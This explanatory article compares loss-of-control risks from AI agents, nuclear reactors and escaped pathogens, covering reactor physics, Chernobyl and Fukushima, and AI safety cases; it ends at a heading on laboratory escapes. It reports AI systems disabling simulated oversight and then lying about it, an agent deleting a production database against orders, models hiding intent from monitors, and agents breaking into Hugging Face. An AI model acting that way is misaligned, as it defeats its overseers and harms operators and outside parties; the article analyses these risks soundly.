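# Autonomous machines, nuclear energy and biotechnology: how their safety risks compare, and whether robots should be treated as tools

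## What is being compared, and what does it mean to lose control?

Autonomous machines are robots and software systems that choose their actions without step-by-step human instruction. Most of the newer ones run on artificial intelligence (AI), software for tasks that would normally take human intelligence. People often group them with nuclear technology and biotechnology as inventions that could do harm on a very large scale. The comparison became common in politics after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives three examples from the period that followed. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that named extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an AI equivalent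 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power plants.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines pose a different threat from a bomb, because they can copy themselves while a bomb explodes only once. He came close to calling them more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because he expected the power to destroy to pass from states to individuals who would need only knowledge. By contrast, Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime had argued two years earlier, in *Just Another Artifact* (1998), that AI's real dangers are those of any other artefact (anything that people design and make for a purpose), namely that the people in control of it may be careless or malevolent. They returned to the argument in a second paper in 2011.

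The two claims conflict less than they seem to. A self-copying robot could be an artefact for which its makers are wholly responsible and still be impossible to recall. How far the two sides disagree depends on what each means by danger and control.

### Hazard, risk and autonomy

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A steep staircase is a hazard, but the risk is small for a fit adult in daylight and much larger for a ninety-year-old carrying laundry down it in the dark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, makes the same distinction. Comparisons of technologies easily go wrong by confusing the two. For example, plutonium is a worse hazard than a ladder, but ladders kill far more people in an ordinary year.

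An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a kitchen fire from a forgotten pan. Misuse is deliberately using a technology to cause harm, such as committing arson with the same stove. Bryson and Kime also count carelessness as misuse, which suits their point that people are to blame either way. The narrower sense is more useful for safety work because accidents and deliberate harm need different remedies. Smoke alarms and automatic cut-offs help against forgotten pans but do little to stop an arsonist.

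Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Fertiliser feeds crops, but some kinds can also be used to make explosives. Klyman and Piliero give the example of an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Autonomy comes in degrees. An ordinary vacuum cleaner has none, and a robot vacuum has a little. The robot picks its own route around the room, but a person decides which room it cleans. An AI agent has more autonomy because it pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. When someone asks it to arrange a trip, it searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. Bengio and colleagues write that agents do this "with little to no human oversight".

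An autonomous system need not be conscious or hostile. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities such as deception only by what a system observably does, and they leave open whether it experiences anything. An autonomous system may also be misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developer or user, but it need not be, and a robot vacuum that swallows a sock, for example, has only malfunctioned.

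### Four things called loss of control

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Loss of control can then mean the same thing for a reactor, a virus and a robot: the people responsible can no longer direct, correct or stop it, or can do so only at extreme cost.

Actual usage varies much more. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked up "loss of control" in the official documents of several safety-critical industries. In the car industry it can mean a skid, in aviation leaving the intended flight path, and in cybersecurity unauthorised access to personal data. Nuclear regulators use it both for a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, and for a radioactive source that its licensed owner has mislaid. They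 concluded that the meanings varied too much to be of much help with AI, but that may be premature. The cases that matter for a comparison with nuclear technology and biotechnology fall into three groups by mechanism, and AI agents add a fourth.

People can lose control of a process when it runs away. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases particles that can split other atoms, and the operators' job is to hold the rate steady. If the rate climbs faster than they can bring it down, they have lost control, even if no radioactive material has left the building. A runaway process of this kind stays in one place and needs fuel to continue.

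People can lose control of something because it spreads. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory multiplies in each new host, and no switch can turn it off everywhere. People regain control by finding the carriers, protecting everyone else, or waiting. Software can spread too. Bryson and Kime describe the internet worm of the 1980s, a program written to move from computer to computer. A mistake in the code made it also run away inside each machine, copying itself until the processor stalled, and it disabled many computers around the world.

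One way to lose control is through theft or copying. Somebody can steal fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, or copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that largely determine its output. Control then passes to another person without any malfunction, and that person may use the material or model exactly as its design allows. The owner can notice stolen plutonium more easily because it is missing from the inventory, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Klyman and Piliero argue that shipments of reactors, fuel and centrifuges between countries are also fairly easy to spot, whereas little can stop the spread of a model once its developer has released it openly, and the new holder can cheaply remove its guardrails by training it a little further.

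Finally, a system can act against its operators. An AI agent whose operators want to stop it might hide what it is doing, disable the monitoring or copy itself to another computer. Bengio and colleagues report rudimentary laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. This case is unusual because the countermeasure becomes part of the problem the system is solving, whereas uranium does not adapt to a control rod. Biology offers a partial precedent, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes to DDT, both of which Joy mentions, but this resistance arises through selection over many generations, without any plan.

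### Which of the four the International AI Safety Report covers

Bengio and colleagues define loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, rather than only one, such as playing chess or sorting images.

The definition requires that a system be outside the control of "anyone", so it excludes theft alone, because a thief who runs a stolen model has control of it. It also excludes a runaway process that an engineer can end by pulling a plug. It chiefly covers systems that act against their operators. Such a system could do so partly by spreading, and the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant include replication, the ability to create and maintain copies of itself. They leave aside what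 they call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own authority becomes nominal. Joy quotes a passage about this, in which society depends on its machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

An active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the setting is (a power grid or a shop's help desk, for example), the channels through which the system can affect the world, and the permissions it holds. A person can deliberately create the propensity by designing or instructing a system to undermine control, so misuse can lead to a loss of control, and the two categories overlap.

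Other definitions draw the boundary elsewhere, and the differences have consequences:

- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), a paper that applies a method of hazard analysis from safety engineering, gives the full wording, which names deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. There is no requirement that recovery be hard.
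- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside systems that actively undermine it.
- *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of Bengio and colleagues but separates "extremely costly" from "impossible". The reason is practical: an emergency plan for getting control back is worth having only where control can come back.

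Stix and colleagues show how much this matters with a case from ordinary use, in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the Safety Report's, because the company could easily take charge of the system again. People who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about whether AI has already gone out of control.

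One way around the dispute is to distinguish degrees of loss of control. Stix and colleagues propose three: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. The scale applies reasonably well to other technologies (Chernobyl would count as bounded), but the literature behind it is thin. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and judged only 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate, four of which end in extinction. Half of the estimates rest on their own rough calculations, and they acknowledge that the boundaries are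 not exact.

### Power plants and bombs, escapes and attacks

Nuclear power plants do harm when they fail, whereas nuclear weapons do harm when they work as intended. The risk from a plant therefore depends on whether its barriers will hold, and the risk from a weapon on who has it and what would make them use it. Public comparisons with AI often switch between the two. The scientists' letter named nuclear war, while the regulator that Altman took as his model oversees power plants. Joy's contrast has the same weakness, since he compared self-copying machines with a bomb that goes off once. The machines would have looked less unusual beside a reactor, where the danger also comes from a process that multiplies.

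Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology can at least be separated. Klyman and Piliero point out that a plant can produce electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, the steps a bomb-maker needs. US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries rest on this distinction. AI has no comparable line, because no particular capability or mode of operation marks a system as peaceful.

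Biotechnology risks also need to be separated into deliberate attacks and accidents. Bengio and colleagues define a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin released deliberately to cause disease, death or incapacitation. A laboratory accident may release the same organism, but without that intention. Joy moves from one kind of risk to the other within a page, first recalling a novel in which a bereaved biologist builds a plague for revenge, then worrying about replicators that get out of control by themselves. Better containment would help prevent accidental escapes, but it would do little to stop someone like the biologist, who wants the plague to get out.

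A fair comparison treats accidents and attacks separately. Reactor accidents, laboratory escapes and malfunctioning AI agents belong in one group, and nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI used by an attacker belong in the other. Theft connects the two groups, because nuclear material, organisms or model weights stolen from a well-run civil stock can be used in an attack. The claim that "AI is more dangerous than nuclear technology" is too vague to be true or false unless the speaker specifies which group they mean.

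### What an analogy can and cannot do

The 1998 and 2000 claims are both arguments by analogy. Bryson and Kime liken AI to levers and pulleys, which also magnify human mistakes, while Joy likens robots to organisms and contrasts them with bombs. Klyman and Piliero mention a University of Cambridge list of 55 analogies for AI. For one of these, nuclear weapons, they list ten similarities to AI and ten features that only AI has.

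Such a catalogue is good for finding questions. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce. AI also has, up to a point, a scarce ingredient that governments could count, which is the advanced chips that train large models. Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the world's computing power at more than two-thirds. Comparisons that fail can be just as useful, such as the one showing that AI has no line between civil and military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, which raises the question of whether states might do the same for dangerous AI incidents.

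Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences, but they judge the differences more significant, based on what makes a technology easy to restrict. They compare AI with the bomb in order to discuss how AI spreads between states, so their similarities include arms races and acquisition by third parties. Neither list includes a system that acts against its operators, and someone who knew AI only through this analogy would probably never think to ask about that possibility.

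An analogy also cannot supply a probability. The accident rate of a type of reactor is the number of accidents divided by the total years that such reactors have run. Applying that rate to AI agents would require showing that their failures arise from a similar process at a similar pace, and a list of shared features does not show that. AI's own record is not yet long enough to supply a useful estimate either. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI had not caused mass deaths, but a short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If a type of disaster has not occurred in *n* years, and its yearly rate is constant, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/*n*. Four years without a disaster give a limit of 0.75 a year, so the true rate could still be high. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for systems that change every few months.

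Any estimate therefore has to come from evidence about AI systems themselves, which so far supports qualitative judgments better than numerical ones. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" and treats that as enough reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would make such a scenario possible.

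## How does a nuclear plant get out of control, and how is that prevented?

A nuclear power plant uses the heat from splitting atoms to make steam, which drives a turbine. Its operators have to keep the chain reaction steady, carry heat away from the fuel and keep radioactive material inside the building. Operators at Chernobyl lost control of the reaction, while at Three Mile Island and Fukushima the fuel overheated after the reaction had stopped. The amount of radioactive material that reached the public depended largely on how well the building contained it.

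### The chain reaction and its speed

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two smaller nuclei and releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons leave the core or are absorbed by material that doesn't split, and others split more nuclei. MIT's course notes *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects* define the multiplication factor, *k*, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The power stays level if *k* is exactly 1, falls if it is lower and rises if it is higher. Operators lower *k* by pushing in control rods, which contain neutron absorbers such as boron, and raise it by pulling the rods out.

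The speed of the growth depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation takes *l* seconds on average, and the power starts at P₀, then after *t* seconds it is

P = P₀ × e^((k − 1) × t / l), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose that *k* is 1.001, so that each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last. More than 99% of neutrons are prompt, meaning that they are released at the moment of splitting, and a prompt neutron takes about 0.0001 seconds to cause the next split. If all neutrons were prompt, the power would grow in one second by a factor of e^(0.001/0.0001) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A reactor idling at 1 MW would then reach 22,000 MW within a second, according to slides from BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency. The growth is sensitive to the generation time. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives only 117-fold growth for a generation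 time of 0.00021 seconds, though that is still far too fast for anyone to control.

Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive late. Some fragments left by a split are unstable and emit a neutron only when they decay, on average about 13 seconds later. These delayed neutrons are rare, but so slow that they account for most of the average time between generations. nuceng.ca's *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for a Canadian reactor type whose prompt neutrons take 0.001 seconds, calculates that average as 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds. With that generation time, a *k* of 1.001 raises the power by only about 1% in a second, which leaves ample time to move a control rod.

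The average is valid only while the reaction cannot keep itself going without the delayed neutrons. MIT shows where this stops being true by following 10,000 neutrons through one generation:

| Increase in *k* above 1 | Prompt neutrons in the next generation | Delayed neutrons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,935 | 65 | Power stays level |
| About 0.003 | 9,968 | 65 | Power rises slowly, since the prompt neutrons alone fall short of 10,000 |
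| About 0.01 | 10,032 | 66 | Power runs away on prompt neutrons alone |

A reactor becomes prompt critical when *k* exceeds about 1.0065, and its power then grows at a rate set by the prompt neutrons. Bombs are designed to work this way. Operators of a power reactor never have more than a small fraction of that 0.0065 margin available to them. The margin is so important that reactor physicists use it as a unit, called the dollar, which they divide into cents.

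Delayed neutrons also make a reactor slow to respond to its controls. In another of MIT's examples, an operator has been raising the power and starts to push the rods back in. The power keeps rising for ten more seconds because fragments formed earlier are still releasing neutrons. An operator who waits until the gauge shows the intended power before acting will therefore overshoot it.

### Feedback and leftover heat

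Most power reactors partly correct a rise in power on their own. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting. The cooling water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium, but hotter water is less dense and slows them less. Both effects lower *k* when the power rises. This negative feedback works without instruments, electricity or operator attention. Some research reactors depend on it completely. Training notes from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describe how operators of TRIGA reactors deliberately make them prompt critical for an instant to produce a pulse of neutrons. The specially designed fuel then heats up and ends the pulse without intervention.

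Feedback can also speed up the reaction. The Soviet RBMK reactors at Chernobyl used graphite to slow the neutrons, while the water mostly absorbed them. When water boiled into steam, less of it was left to absorb neutrons, so *k* rose, which produced more heat and more steam.

Negative feedback and control rods can stop the chain reaction, but they cannot stop the fragments already in the fuel from decaying. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) explains that these fragments stay radioactive and give off heat whatever the operators do. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the previous power immediately after shutdown, 2% after an hour and 1% after a day. One day after shutdown, a large reactor that had produced 3,000 MW of heat would still be producing 30 MW, enough to boil away more than ten litres of water every second. If nobody replaces that water, the fuel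 eventually melts, so operators have to keep cooling it for weeks, which takes pumps, water and usually electricity.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they also thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Without enough water to cool it, about half the core melted.

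The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people living nearby received a smaller average dose than a chest X-ray gives, and it attributes no deaths to the accident. The epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues disputed this in 1997, after finding more lung cancer and leukaemia where they estimated that the plume had been thickest. An earlier team had drawn no such conclusion from the same data, and radiation could explain the result only if the doses had been far higher than the official estimates.

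On 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators were running a safety test to see whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps during a blackout. They let the reactor's power fall too low, then pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it. In this state, boiling strongly affected *k*. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips entered the core first, displaced water and briefly raised *k* further. According to *CANDU Fundamentals*, the power rose to an estimated 100 times its normal maximum in less than two seconds, and *k* went about 0.025 beyond the prompt-critical point. Even fast protective systems need about a second to take effect. The explosion tore the reactor open. The plant had no containment building like Three Mile Island's, and the burning core sent radioactive material across Europe for ten days.

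Two workers died within hours and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness in the following months. The disagreement is about cancer:

- The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 people would eventually die among the roughly 600,000 most exposed.
- Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, at the World Health Organization's cancer agency, estimated in 2006 that there would be about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.
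- Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

Much of the gap arises because the teams counted different groups of people. They all assumed that risk is proportional to dose, however small. Under that assumption, a one-in-a-million risk spread over 500 million people means 500 deaths. No survey could find these among the about 100 million people who would die of cancer anyway, so counting is unlikely to settle the toll. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to project deaths at such low doses for the same reason.

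At Fukushima, the three reactors that were running on 11 March 2011 shut down when the earthquake struck. The grid failed, and diesel generators ran the cooling pumps. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high hit the plant, which was designed for a wave of less than six metres. It flooded the generators and electrical switchboards. The chain reaction had stopped, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, and the three cores melted over the next few days. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in several of the buildings, and radioactive material spread over land and sea.

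Nobody died of acute radiation sickness after the Fukushima accident, but the Japanese government has since attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to it. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated in 2012 that the radiation would cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide (range 15 to 1,100), whereas the UN committee expects no detectable increase. The authorities in Fukushima prefecture have recorded more than 2,000 deaths related to displacement and its aftermath, many of them among elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes. The tsunami alone would have displaced some of these people. Even so, the evacuation probably killed many more people than the radiation did, so an emergency plan can itself be a serious hazard.

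### Deaths per unit of electricity

Still, nuclear power has killed few people for the amount of electricity it has produced. Hannah Ritchie's compilation for Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, gives about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power and 24.6 for coal, about 800 times as many. Most of the coal deaths come from air pollution during ordinary operation, and the coal estimate is based on a 2007 study of European plants.

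The nuclear figure includes about 2,300 deaths from Fukushima and 430 from Chernobyl, and a critic could fairly object that the Chernobyl estimate is low. Fairlie and Sumner's range goes as high as 60,000. Ritchie's numbers imply that reactors had generated about 90,000 terawatt-hours, so using 60,000 for Chernobyl would raise the rate to about 0.7 deaths per terawatt-hour, still some 35 times lower than coal's.

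Averages like this are the right measure for choosing between power stations. They are less useful for judging the worst a technology could do, because deaths from reactors are concentrated in rare accidents, unlike the steady deaths from coal.

### Barriers that fail together

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means using several successive safeguards so that no single failure causes an accident. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive fragments, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and in most plants a thick concrete building encloses everything. Designers also plan safeguards in sequence. They try first to prevent faults, then to catch them early, then to cool the core if a fault is not caught early, then to limit the damage from a melted core, and finally to protect the people outside.

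Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a common cause that makes all three fail at once, such as a flood or a maintenance crew making the same mistake on each one. The probability of such an event is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Independent failures of all three add less than one in a million. The barriers are therefore about a thousand times more likely to all fail than in the first calculation, and adding a fourth with the same weakness would barely help. The remedy is to make the barriers different from one another or to keep them apart.

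At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out the supply from 12 of the site's 13 emergency generators. The one that kept working was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. It supplied two reactors, and neither melted down.

Engineers estimate the probability of such sequences with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event that could lead to trouble, list the safeguards that would have to fail before the core was damaged, and multiply the probabilities, adjusting for failures that share a cause. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its generators then fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten. This sequence would damage the core with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 per year, or about once in 200,000 years. The analysts do the same for every other sequence they can think of and add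 up the results to estimate the plant's overall risk of core damage. They also rank the sequences to see which pump or procedure is worth improving first.

The first full assessment of this kind, the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the three accidents melted or destroyed five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the study covered American designs and three of the five cores melted in a single event. It still suggests that such assessments tend to underestimate the total risk, probably because analysts leave out causes that nobody had thought of or taken seriously. But the study did identify small leaks and operators' mistakes as major contributors to the risk, and both occurred in the Three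 Mile Island accident four years later.

### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no number of safeguards would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work for the commission on Three Mile Island, he classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake can wait a few days. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will sometimes combine in ways that nobody understands until it is too late. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure.

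Perrow gave two reasons why better engineering and management would not help much. First, every added safety device is another part that can interact with the rest, and the relief valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device. Second, the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires people to follow central orders at once, while complexity requires the person on the spot to stop and think. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

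Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant. The carriers seemed to have solved Perrow's dilemma by switching between kinds of organisation. In routine work the crew followed rank, but during flight operations authority moved to whoever knew most, and the most junior sailor could stop a landing by reporting an obstruction on the deck. These organisations also trained constantly, duplicated important checks and rewarded people for admitting mistakes.

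The Berkeley group's work showed that high reliability was possible, though the group had picked organisations that had not yet had a disaster. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that Perrow's fit the evidence better. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so it sent pilots there running to nuclear-armed aircraft. With a good deal of luck, an officer stopped the aircraft on the runway.

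Of the three reactor accidents, Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory best. The other two look more like ordinary negligence. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the graphite tips at another plant in 1983, and in 2008 Fukushima's owner had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. In both cases somebody knew of the danger and the organisation failed to act, which suggests that heeding the warnings could have prevented the accidents.

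### What AI developers have borrowed

AI companies have adopted much of this vocabulary and some of the practice. The main borrowing is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case requires the developer to show why the system is safe, whereas a checklist only records whether certain tests took place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It argues that their use for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, needs rethinking.

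On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This moves the safety case earlier than Buhl and colleagues' definition might suggest, because a model in training can already do harm if it gets out of its test environment, as several did in 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would each be able to veto a run, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time. A reactor's protective system similarly shuts the reactor down unless conditions are right for it to keep going. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI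 models safer* adds that developers would store the agents' records so that nobody could alter them later. It also notes that the guidelines have a large gap because they don't cover deployment of the finished model, either inside or outside the company.

By November OpenAI was describing its safeguards as defence in depth. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sealed test environments, monitoring of what the models write and do, training for reliable behaviour, and controls on the wider system, and reports that training now takes place without live internet access. The calculation with the three barriers is a good reason to ask how independent these layers are. Monitoring, for example, works better when a model spells out its reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model may omit an intention to cheat. A model that was better than expected at finding loopholes might get through the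 test environment and past the monitor, so that both layers failed from a common cause. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how likely this is.

David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks the AI industry remains far from the nuclear standard. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he argues in *The Atlantic* that AI companies lack a power plant's layers of redundancy and slow planning, and that a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. He saw the practices behind the first claim from the inside, and OpenAI's own description of safety cases as something it is still building towards also supports it. His experience gives less support to the second claim, which is a forecast.

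Risk thresholds changed more in moving from nuclear power to AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level. Nuclear regulators can define an acceptable level numerically, and the American regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on what a model can do. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. A model at either level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but how often harm may happen depends on a judgement about what counts as sufficient.

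InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a more recent proposal by OpenAI to tie safeguards to a measure of capability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Reactor operators also rely on an indirect measure. According to MIT, they cannot measure reactivity (how far *k* is from 1) directly, so they judge it by how fast the power rises. They can do this because an equation connects the two, but nobody has such an equation for perplexity and the chance of an accident.

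The same lack makes probabilistic assessment hard to transfer to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) presents a version of the method for AI and describes the obstacles, including that AI systems adapt to new contexts and that people cannot easily see how these systems work. It also recommends that assessors cover effects on society at large, which a reactor analyst can mostly leave to others. An analyst can still use the method to list the ways an agent might escape a test environment, ask what would stop it at each step, and look for a single event that would defeat several safeguards.

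Nuclear analysts have a better basis for estimating the probability of an accident than AI analysts do. They can use physics to predict how a reactor will respond to a given change in *k*, even in a design that nobody has built. They also have failure rates for pumps, valves and generators from decades of use in many plants, and these parts change little from year to year. AI analysts have no comparable theory to predict how a larger model will behave after a new kind of training, and records from the old model may not apply to its successor. OpenAI similarly attributes the difficulty of matching nuclear rigour to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Until analysts have such a theory or relevant records, a one-in-a-million risk estimate for an AI system would mostly reflect its author's confidence.

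### Is nuclear power the right comparison?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nuclear power is a better precedent for non-military AI than nuclear weapons are. They don't expect countries to compete by neglecting AI safety, because a country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build power plants. Because people felt the effects of nuclear accidents locally, a backlash held the power industry back in many countries.

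They are right about the category, since deterrents to a nuclear attack, such as the threat of retaliation, don't prevent accidents like a stuck valve. Their claim about races is roughly right too, but Soviet reactors were unsafe even without a race. The Soviet Union built the RBMK reactor without a full containment building because it wanted a lot of electricity cheaply.

The claim that harm falls locally is much weaker, and Chernobyl is the obvious evidence against it. The outside world learned of the accident when radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. British authorities restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. Cardis and colleagues estimate that up to half of the resulting cancers other than thyroid cancer will occur outside Belarus, Ukraine and the most contaminated parts of Russia. The Soviet Union suffered the worst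 harm, since people near the plant received by far the highest doses and lost their homes. But a large part of the harm fell on countries that had no say in the reactor's design, a situation in which, by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, we should expect too little care.

The backlash also crossed borders. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany sped up its exit after Fukushima. An operator could therefore lose its business because of an accident on another continent. In 1989, operators responded by forming a worldwide association to inspect one another's plants. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion but weakens their premise, because harm that spreads can also give an industry a reason to cooperate.

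AI accidents may spread further than fallout. Radioactive material thins out with distance and decays over time, but a program doesn't weaken as it is copied. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, harming a company that was not running the test. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that escapes and copies itself, but they discuss it separately, as a case of misalignment. Leaving this case out makes their argument about accidents easier to defend, but it also means the argument covers less of what people fear.

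Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the danger to come mainly from deployment, and they see no rush to deploy AI carelessly. But the Hugging Face break-in happened before deployment, at the stage where they agree race rhetoric is strongest. There is some evidence of competitive pressure at that stage too. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A company has reasons to emphasize the disadvantages of its own caution. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation can remove this kind of pressure between companies in one country, but a national regulator would have a harder time removing it between countries.

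Nuclear power remains the better comparison for accidents, but the comparison is less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Nuclear power's good safety record came from known physics, decades of operating data and operators who had reason to worry about one another's mistakes. The Chernobyl reactor was badly designed and run by a secretive organisation, and much of the harm from the accident fell on other countries.

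## How do organisms escape from laboratories, and can they be recalled?

Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, which thinned out as it travelled, a pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease) can multiply as it spreads. A laboratory worker may carry home a tiny amount of virus, and a month later there may be far more of it in the world. The harm therefore depends less on the size of the release than on whether the infection reaches new hosts faster than the old ones recover or die.

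### Why many escapes die out

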